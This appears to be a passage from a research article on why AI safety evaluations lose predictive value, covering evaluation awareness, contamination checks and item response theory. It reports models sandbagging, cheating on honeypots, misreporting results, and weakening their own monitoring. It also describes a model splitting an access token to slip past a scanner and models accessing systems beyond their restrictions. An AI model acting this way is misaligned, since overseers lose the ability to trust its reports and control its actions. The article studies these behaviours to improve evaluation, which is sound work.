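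The simulated conversations were close to real use on all three measures, but this comparison used GPT-5.2 to replay its own conversations. Before a real release, the new model would continue conversations in which an older model had written the earlier replies, and it might detect the change of style.

Training can increase metagaming even when nobody intends it. In March 2026 OpenAI described a period of o3's training that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over that period, although the training included no tasks of that kind. In one of these tests, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

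Later safety training had opposite effects on two tests. On one that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On the other, where the model learns that a high score will stop its developers from releasing it, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%.

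### Six models that did worse when tested

In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined how agents respond when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models they examined made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test and so look safer than it is.

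Part of this difference could arise because test writers tend to choose difficult scenarios, where a warning may be harder to interpret than in everyday work. But a separate experiment shows that how a model interprets the test also affects its results. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models that they were in an evaluation, the success rate did not change significantly. Telling them what the evaluation was checking raised the rate substantially, and naming a wrong objective lowered it substantially.

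SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the study, gives results for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The model succeeded 92% of the time when told in its instructions that the test was checking respect for warnings, but 18% of the time when told that it was checking resistance to prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page or a file. A model on guard against it might well dismiss a genuine warning as a trick, which would explain why stating the wrong objective lowered the success rate so much.

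The same mechanism could explain the gap between evaluation and production. The models with the largest gaps also most often wrote down wrong guesses about what the evaluation was testing. This is only a correlation across six models, but it fits the experiment. A user at work rarely has a hidden purpose, so a model that takes a warning at face value will usually be right. In a staged scenario, the same model may look for a hidden purpose and respond to the wrong one.

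### A model that cheated less when told

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, provides evidence in the other direction. It describes an experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task that tempts an agent with an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

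If Fable 5.2 recognised a similar test without being told, the score would understate its ordinary rate of cheating by a factor of about five. But the experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Peralice tested only one task, chosen because Fable 5.2 cheats on it, and one added line, chosen as the most telling of several from earlier work. Both choices make a large effect more likely than it would be on a typical test.

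Other runs suggest that a low rate of cheating on honeypots can mislead in another way. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of these tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Some of the flagged runs first looked like false alarms because the model's account of its work seemed honest, but closer inspection showed that it had misreported numbers in its own code. It also exploited flaws in a coding task that wasn't designed as a honeypot. peralice concludes, again tentatively, that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

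The results for Fable 5.2 and for OpenAI's six models conflict less than they seem to. The line that peralice added revealed both that the task was a test and roughly what the test was measuring. An agent that learns its behaviour is under scrutiny can easily infer that it should not cheat. In OpenAI's experiment, only information about what was being measured made a significant difference. To find out which part of the line mattered, someone would have to tell Fable 5.2 only that it was in a test, and then tell it the same thing along with a misleading objective.

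### What does 43% mean?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, also contains evidence about evaluation awareness. Anthropic ran automated audits that put the model in many invented situations, and an investigator examined each transcript with interpretability tools. These tools are meant to detect what a model represents internally, including things it does not write down. A judge then scored the evidence for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. The score was 6 or higher for 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

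cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credits the company with measuring the phenomenon and admitting that it reduces confidence in the results, but argues that the card leaves readers unable to adjust for it. It is unclear even how common the awareness is. A score of 6 or more means that awareness appeared to shape something the model did. Transcripts in which the model recognised the test and carried on regardless score between 2 and 5, so the share with any awareness at all could be well above 43%.

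The more serious omission, in cheema's view, is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In some transcripts the model may have dropped a plan to deceive someone. In others it may have guessed wrongly what the auditor wanted and behaved worse, as OpenAI's models did, or made a choice with no bearing on safety.

An invented example shows how much the estimated rate of misconduct depends on what awareness does to the model's behaviour. Suppose the audits find misconduct in 1% of transcripts, all of it in the 57% that awareness did not affect. If the model would have misbehaved equally often in the other 43% without awareness, its real rate is 1/0.57, or about 1.75%. But the situations most likely to prompt misconduct may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. If the model would have misbehaved in 10% of the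 affected transcripts, the real rate would be 5.3%. If awareness had instead caused the misconduct, the real rate would be below 1%.

Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave the same way whether or not it suspects one. By that standard, the 43% is a bad sign whichever way the behaviour changed, if the judge read the internal evidence correctly. A judge's opinion that awareness of a test influenced a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the awareness and checks whether the choice changes.

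### Measuring the size of the gap

Safety tests can therefore overstate or understate how often a model fails in real use, so no general correction will work. Raising every failure rate to account for models behaving better when tested would have made the results for OpenAI's six agents even less accurate. An evaluator who instead assumed that tests overstate failures could badly underestimate how often a model like Fable 5.2 fails.

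To measure the gap for a particular model, a developer would need test and production situations that call for the same decision and are about equally difficult, with the same graders marking both. The developer could estimate how much of the gap comes from evaluation awareness by replaying real conversations unchanged, with a statement that this is a test, and with a correct or incorrect account of the test's purpose. Assigning these versions at random would rule out difficulty as an explanation for different results. Using several wordings would show whether an effect like the one on Fable 5.2 depends on a single sentence.

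Such comparisons require a lot of data when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 2,300 runs in each setting. For failure rates closer to those in ChatGPT, such as 20 and 40 per 100,000, the developer needs about 118,000 runs in each. Collecting that many is feasible for short replies but expensive for agents that work for hours.

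How closely test results match real use also depends on which real use they are compared with. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, covers about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public collection of sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening the monitoring or review of its work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two groups differed in their users, tasks and mix of models, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. A test that exactly matched the rate of overstatement in one group would be wrong by a factor of about 18 for the other.

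Developers combine several imperfect methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring of models during training and internal use, deployment simulation, and adversarial audits that search for hidden problems. The company has also begun to track the gap between evaluation and production directly. It found that better results on tests built from the incidents with its long-running model led to safer behaviour in production.

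However, according to SEIKOURI, OpenAI's December account reports that each new generation of its models recognises or suspects tests more often. A scenario that seemed real to one model may look staged to the next, which is another way an evaluation can become less predictive without any change to its items.

Most of the evidence so far on whether OpenAI's evaluations match real use comes from OpenAI itself. In November 2026, the company agreed to let an outside group check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices, review its internal alignment evaluations, and report publicly on how well those evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

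## How can an evaluator tell that a test has decayed?

Most evaluators have less to work with than Transluce's staff will have at OpenAI. They have a test, its past scores, and API access to a model. The scores alone can't show decay. The most direct way to measure decay is to compare the scores with production data, but usually only the developer has that data. The next most direct way is to write a second test, which anyone with enough time and money can do.

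### Writing the test again

A parallel form is a second test built to the same specification as the first, with new items. The rebuilt ImageNet test and GSM1k are examples. The evaluator runs a model on both forms, using the same settings and scorer. A model that does much worse on the new form may have an inflated score on the old one, but the new items may also be harder, as they probably were for ImageNet. To check whether they are harder, the evaluator also gives both forms to an older model whose training ended before the old items existed. That model can't have seen either form, so any difference between its scores must come from difficulty or luck.

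Suppose each form has 400 items and the results are as follows.

| Model | Failures on the old form | Failures on the new form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2 (0.5%) | 24 (6%) | 5.5 points |
| Older | 40 (10%) | 48 (12%) | 2 points |

Taken alone, the new model's results look conclusive, since luck would almost never produce a gap of 5.5 points between equally difficult forms. But the older model's results suggest that the new form is about two points harder, which leaves an excess drop of 3.5 points. All four failure rates contribute to the standard error of that figure:

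SE = √((0.005 × 0.995 + 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 400) ≈ 0.025

Dividing 0.035 by the standard error gives *z* ≈ 1.4, which is below the conventional threshold of 1.96, so the gap is not yet evidence of decay. The same gap would reach the threshold with about 800 items per form. An evaluator planning such a study should write more, because with 800 items a true excess of 3.5 points would reach significance only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,650 items per form.

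Roughly three-quarters of the variance comes from the older model, which fails more often. Testing several older models would reduce the variance, though not by much if they all fail the same items. The formula also treats the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same items. If they tend to fail the same ones, the true standard error is smaller. But even if the older model failed every item that the new one failed, *z* would only be about 1.86.

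In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) built a parallel form for part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They wrote the new items without help from language models and accepted the set only after it passed four checks. Models that predate TruthfulQA had to score about the same on both sets, and the sets could not differ significantly on a measure of similarity in meaning. A trained classifier and human readers each had to be unable to reliably tell old items from new ones.

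Some of the 20 models then tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public items than on the new ones, and GPT-4 scored 11 points higher. The check on whether the two sets were equally difficult was not very precise. The three older models did 1.2 to 3.3 points worse on one set than on the other, with margins of error of up to 8 points, so the new items could be several points harder or easier. Such a difference in difficulty could explain a small gap but probably not one of 16 points.

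Haimes and colleagues had to leave out the adversarial part of TruthfulQA because they could not repeat the selection of its questions. TruthfulQA's makers had discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. The makers of many safety tests select items in a similar way, so they should keep the models they used, or at least those models' answers.

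A parallel form can miss an inflated score if training on the old items also improves performance on the new ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so a parallel form would have shown no gap. Even when reworded items made up four in 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points.

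The improvement did not carry over to a related test, TrueDetective, which suggests that Olmo 3 had learned something specific to MuSR. This evidence is weak because the model scored near chance on TrueDetective. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies of half the items raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the other. A parallel form would therefore have revealed only the 5-point difference, less than half of the inflation. To detect the rest, an evaluator would need a different kind of test of the same ability.

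### Tracking individual items

Item response theory can show which items have changed. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, which on a refusal test means its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. An evaluator estimates all three from a table of which models passed which items. The numbers below are invented to show how an item can change.

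| Item | *a* | *b* | Weaker model passes (*θ* = −1) | Stronger model passes (*θ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When first used | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| After its difficulty drifts | 2 | −2 | 88% | 99.8% |
| After it loses discrimination | 0.2 | 0 | 45% | 55% |

If one item becomes much easier while similar items don't, it may have leaked. An item may stop separating strong models from weak ones because some weak models have memorised it. A change in the scorer could have the same effect, so an evaluator can use these patterns to choose which items to investigate, but not to identify the cause.

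The method can't detect a change that affects every item equally. Only the difference between a model's ability *θ* and an item's difficulty *b* enters the formula, so lowering every difficulty by one unit has the same effect as raising every model's ability by one. If the whole test leaks at once, the models will seem to have improved. The evaluator needs some fresh items to tell a leak from a real improvement.

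The formula also gives another way to read the worked example, by treating extra difficulty as a shift in the log-odds of failing, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The older model's failure rate rose from 10% to 12%, a shift of 0.20. The same shift would raise the new model's failure rate only from 0.5% to 0.6%. That leaves an excess drop of 5.4 points in the new model's pass rate, with a *z* of about 3, which would count as evidence of decay.

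The right calculation depends on why the new form is harder. Subtracting points works if about eight of the 400 new items are faulty, or so hard that every model fails them. The log-odds version works if all the new items are slightly harder. To find out, the evaluator can read the new model's 24 failures and check which of those items the older model also failed. The log-odds result also depends heavily on the new model's two failures on the old form, so it would be unwise to rely on it without more data.

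### Eight safety tests and 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-parameter formula to results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which published the study in August.

The researchers first asked how many different things the eight benchmarks measure. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, and three factors explained 77%. They call these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They consider it well established that there are at least two factors, but are less certain about the third.

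Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. An average of the three could therefore stay constant while a model became much stricter. An evaluator has to track the two kinds of score separately to notice this.

The researchers also built short adaptive tests, which choose each item according to the model's earlier answers. An item is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of passing it. At the same discrimination, an item with a 99% chance of a pass gives only about a twenty-fifth as much information. This is the item-level counterpart of a high saturation index. Adaptive tests of about ten items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random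 items. With 50 items, however, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* similarly shortened some tests about a hundredfold, but shortened tests less when their items discriminate about equally well.

Short tests make it practical to check every version of a model. But they are designed to reproduce the full test's score, so if that score no longer predicts real behaviour, the short test's score won't either. Using the same few informative items repeatedly may also make them lose their predictive value sooner.

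The study shows how easily an evaluator could mistake noise for lost discrimination, although it compared models collected over a short period and did not follow items over the years. The researchers split the models into two random halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked them in the other. With ordinary fitting, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A fitting method that limits extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%. The halves differed only by chance, so an evaluator who picks the most discriminating items this year and measures a quarter less discrimination next year may be seeing only noise.

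### Models that behave differently when tested

Evaluators can also use item response theory to detect an unlikely pattern in one model's answers. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones gets a poor score on a person-fit statistic, which compares its answers with those expected at its estimated ability. In human exams, such a pattern can indicate cheating.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit to look for sandbagging, which usually means underperforming on purpose but in their experiment meant being unusually cautious during a test. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as careful as possible, either on every item, only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold so that 10% of ordinary models would be falsely flagged.

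| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 90% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 97% |
| On every item | 35% |

A model that is cautious on every item has the same response pattern as an ordinary cautious model, so a check for unusual patterns can miss it. To catch such cases, the researchers compared each model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate, and this comparison flagged 84% of them. Using the comparison and the pattern check together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind.

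These results come from about 30 runs of each kind, with models that were following a simple instruction. The researchers did not test a model trained to avoid detection. The comparison with earlier ability is also only useful if the earlier result was accurate. If a model has recognised every test since its release, its earlier scores will be just as misleading as its latest one.

Companies also sometimes update the model behind an API without telling evaluators or changing its name, so an old score may describe a model that is no longer there. The researchers checked for this with response fingerprints, comparing a model's answers on 500 chosen items with saved answers. They re-tested 16 API models, which they judged to be 14 distinct models, and correctly identified 13.

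Over two months, one model's results changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation. Such a comparison needs a separate baseline for each model and scorer. The typical model's results differed between runs on 25% of TruthfulQA items, because that benchmark's scorer is sensitive to small changes in wording. On Do-Not-Answer, which uses a different scorer, the figure was 2.8%.

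### Searching the training data

Contamination checks look for one cause of decay, not decay itself. Someone with the training data can search it for the test's text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes overlapping 50-character pieces of a test item and calculates the share that appear in the data. It labels the item clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% to just under 80%, and dirty at 80% or above.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a similar search published in November. The developers looked for eight-word or eight-token matches with 208 benchmarks and found them in at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. This percentage indicates little about how much of a test leaked. In a dataset of ten million documents, it would be 2,600 documents, enough to contain every item in a 500-item test. The developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which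 they report results, so anyone who uses one of the other 190 can't assume that the models never saw it.

The developers acknowledge that their search won't find paraphrased or translated items. Spiesberger and colleagues found training examples that matched test items in content but not in wording, then tried several published filters on them. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the matches for CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, and 0.6% of those for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

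These low figures partly reflect a broad definition of a match, which includes any example that poses the same task or a more general one. Tasks such as flattening a nested list appear in any large collection of code, and many people would call such examples ordinary practice. However, Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items in training data that Olmo 3's developers had filtered. The developers have since fixed the error.

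Outsiders without the training data can search the web for the test questions instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) flagged a question if at least 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared online along with the correct answer. A match shows only that developers could have collected the question.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that test makers put in their files. Developers can filter out any document that contains it. If a model reproduces the string, its training data probably included such a document. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the filtering works only if developers cooperate.

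The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that models including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced one well-known canary string. Reproducing the string does not prove that a model trained on the test. People also put the string in blog posts and discussions about evaluation, and Google looks for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering out every document that contains the string, so a model could learn it from a discussion that contains no test items. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have seen the items in a copy that left it out.

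Test makers can also check whether private items have leaked by attaching a canary string to them and testing whether a model reproduces it. *AgentFairBench* (2026) attaches one string to every private item but publishes the same string in its public files. A model that reproduces the string could have learned it from either source. To conclude that the private items leaked, the maintainers would have to prove that the model's developers never had access to the public files, which would be very hard. A second string used only in the private items would avoid the problem.

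### Does the model prefer the published order?

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to detect a leaked test without the training data. If test makers shuffle their items before publishing them, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. The procedure is as follows:

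1. Divide the test into blocks of consecutive items, such as 50 blocks of 20.
2. Calculate the log-probability that the model gives to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the block many times and calculate the average log-probability of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the result for the published order, and use a *t*-test to check whether the difference is above zero across all the blocks.

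Unlike most contamination tests, the method has a known false positive rate. To see how many leaks it would miss, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included several tests. They detected every test that appeared ten or more times, with *p*-values below one in a billion. They detected none of the three that appeared once, and in a further experiment detection became reliable at about four copies. In the *Hubble* experiments, a single copy raised accuracy on three tests, so a leak can affect scores even when this method can't detect it.

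The guarantee also fails if the order of the items isn't random, for example because they are numbered or sorted by subject. The method can't detect items that leaked separately or in different words. To use it, evaluators need the probabilities that the model gives to text they supply, and Haimes and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI no longer provide these. Evaluators therefore can't use the method on most closed models.

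### Testing one text at a time

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. Researchers measure success by the AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random text outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using open models whose training data is public. The best method had an average score of only 0.68. Zlib, one of the simplest, compares the probability a model assigns to a text with how much a compression program can shrink it. It averaged 0.59 on pre-training text and 0.78 on data from a later stage, which included curated mathematics problems. Leaked test items may therefore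 be easier to detect than ordinary web pages.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods for distinguishing texts that a model had already trained on from texts it had not yet reached in the same shuffled data. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the methods did significantly better than chance.

Earlier studies may have reported more success at detecting training data because their training and comparison texts came from different periods. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as supposed training texts and articles from after 2023 as texts the model had not seen. A simple word-counting program with no access to the model identified 94.7% of the supposed training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Evaluators who compare an old test with newly written items can also mistake differences between periods for evidence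 that a model was trained on the old test.

Outsiders testing a closed model often see only the text of its replies. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tested several text-only detection methods on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all had an AUC of about 0.5, roughly chance. The study could not verify its assumption that the models had trained on articles from 2020, so some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that most detectors can also fall to near chance on reasoning models.

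*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports stronger methods that did better than chance on pre-trained models, but they required training many other models for comparison, which few evaluators can afford.

A weak method could still provide strong evidence about a whole test. With 500 suspected items and 500 fresh ones, chance would typically move the AUC by only about 0.02, so a result of 0.68 would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But the fresh items would have to match the old ones closely. When Shi and colleagues used poorly matched texts, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42. An evaluator who has well-matched fresh items can usually learn more by running the model on them and comparing its scores on the old and fresh items.

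### Comparing scores across many models

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) generalises the comparison in the parallel-form example by using about 20 reference models instead of a single older one. The evaluator gives the reference models both tests and fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the old test from its score on the new one. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test, so the curve predicts 37% on the old test. The model actually scores 72% on the old test, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points.

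The second test can be a reworded version of the old one, a set of new items, or a different test of the same skill. Dekoninck and colleagues tried the method on models they had deliberately contaminated. Comparing scores on the old test with scores on the reworded version detected 89.1% of the models trained on the original items. Using new items instead detected 98.4% of all the contaminated models, including those trained on reworded items. The estimates of how much the scores were inflated were also close to the true values. The method needs only scores, so it works on closed models.

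Its main weakness is the choice of reference models. If they are contaminated too, the method measures only how much more inflated the suspected model's score is than theirs. Using a different test of the same skill for comparison can also produce false alarms. Microsoft's Phi-2 score on GSM8K appeared to be inflated by 39 points, but the researchers suspect that the difference in format was responsible. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while the comparison test required an immediate multiple-choice answer. The experiments used tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the detection rates may not apply to tests of refusals.

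When a contamination check finds nothing, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting "no contamination detected" along with the method and access used, since another method might have found something. They also point out that a test that is clean today may leak into the next web crawl.

### Matching methods to causes

The table lists the most useful method for each cause. A parallel form covers several causes because it measures their effect on the score, but an evaluator can't use it to identify which one changed the score.

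| Cause | Method that can reveal it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of items in training data | Text overlap search, item-order test | Requires the training data, or token probabilities and several copies |
| Reworded copies of items | Parallel form, ConStat with new items | Misses gains that carry over to the new items |
| Training on material in the test's style | A different test of the same behaviour | A change of format can lower scores by itself |
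| Repeated use of the test to choose models | Parallel form | Small effects require many items |
| Reliance on cue words | New items with different wording | A parallel form that keeps the cues will miss it |
| Extra caution on some test items | Person-fit | Only shown to work on models following a prompt |
| A different model behind the same API | Response fingerprint | Requires saved answers and a baseline |
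| Further training, including delayed generalisation | Repeating the test on each version | The score can stay flat while the model is changing |
| New kinds of request from users | Comparison with production data | Outsiders rarely have the data |

Without production data, none of these methods would reveal a model that recognises every test and always behaves more carefully during one. It would score equally well on old and new items, its answers would look like those of an ordinary cautious model, and its earlier scores would be just as inflated.

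Even production data can miss very rare failures and ones that graders overlook. A test of safeguards can also lose its value when attackers invent a new technique. Until someone uses that technique where the evaluator can see it, the old items, the new items and the production data can all suggest that the safeguards still work.

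## When should an evaluation be renewed?

An evaluator usually needs new items to prove that a test has decayed, so one who waits for proof before writing any may wait a long time. Renewing a test means replacing some or all of its items, or changing its scorer or conditions if those have become the problem. Re-testing means running the same test on another model, which a company can do every month for years after the items have stopped being useful.

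### Four triggers

An evaluator can renew a test on fixed dates, with each new model, when a measurement suggests that the test has become less predictive, or after an incident that the test failed to predict.

| Trigger | What it catches late | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A leak, new attack or jump in capability soon after a renewal | Replaces tests that still work |
| Model release | Changes between releases, and models that staff use before release | Rushed work before a launch |
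| Measured signal | Decay that the measurement misses or can't separate from noise | False alarms |
| Incident | Every failure, because it has already happened | New items may resemble the incident too closely |

Renewing evaluations on a fixed schedule is easy to plan and audit. But if a problem starts at a random moment in a six-month cycle, the next renewal is three months away on average.

Renewing a test for each release gives every model fresh items but doesn't account for changes between releases. One developer of safety tests told Li and colleagues that bad advice about drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy had recently become common online. Users can ask an existing model about a new topic like this long before its successor is released.

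Evaluators who use a measured signal to decide when to renew tests can concentrate on those that seem to be failing. But small amounts of decay are hard to detect, and frequent checks produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% false positive rate, 12 independent monthly checks of a sound test have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The signal that an evaluation needs renewing can also come too late. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range took five months to build and went from unsolved to always solved between one model and the next. An evaluator who starts building a replacement only after such a jump will have no useful test for months.

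After an incident, the evaluator knows the failure is real but may not be able to undo its effects. When OpenAI's long-running model got past its restrictions and posted its results to a public repository, the company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 during another organisation's test.

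### What official frameworks require

Companies and regulators mostly set dates for re-testing models or reporting on them, and leave the renewal of the tests to evaluators.

Anthropic found that a short interval between evaluations can lead to rushed work. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In a review a year later, Anthropic (2026) reported that one round had finished three days late because its teams were improving their methods. The company then extended the interval to six months. The review also listed as a possible breach that Anthropic had replaced a placeholder test of autonomy with one it considered stronger, because on one reading it had to amend the policy first. Naming particular tests in a policy can therefore make them harder to renew.

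Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. For internal models, it does so within 30 days of concluding that one could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, which partly closes the gap left by waiting for a release.

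Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI planned to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In response, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a larger revision of its framework.

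Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They also agree to update a report after a serious incident, after a material change to the model, or when new developments undermine the validity of the model's evaluations. This last condition directly addresses evaluation decay, but the code leaves companies to decide how to detect it.

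In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to assess regularly whether their metrics are still appropriate, but it does not specify how often.

### How test makers renew their items

LiveBench, a test of general capabilities, has an unusually explicit renewal schedule. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test would be new roughly every six months. They replace the oldest and easiest tasks first, and keep new questions private for a month.

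The paper describes two completed updates. The first added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132. Models stayed in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.997, while average scores fell by about 1.2% over the two updates. More than 85% of the questions stayed the same in each update, so the correlations are weaker evidence of a stable ranking than they seem. Replacing all the questions could change the order more.

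LiveBench is also easy to renew, because a program can check its answers and its makers can generate many new questions automatically, for example by inserting spelling mistakes into recent abstracts. Many safety items need expert judgement instead. One developer told Li and colleagues that his mental health test had required training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation, because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful.

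MLCommons, an industry consortium, relies more on keeping prompts secret. Its safety test AILuminate, released in December 2024, has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and another 12,000 hidden prompts for official scores. Developers can't train on the hidden prompts directly, but the two sets share a design, so training on the practice prompts could still inflate the official score.

The security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private and runs public contests to collect new attacks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results for each new model and lists 19 contests since September 2024. In the latest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave, of which 157,308 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

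OpenAI also wrote new evaluations based on its models' failures. In one incident, a scanner blocked the long-running model from using an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. A test writer could have invented this sequence, but the incident showed that a model would actually attempt it.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

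OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, after progress on it slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the automatic checks required a function name that was not in the problem description. If no model could solve these 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only about 3 points above 80.9%.

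GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The company then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the test. All three reproduced the original fix or exact problem details for some tasks, which strongly suggests they had seen those tasks in training.

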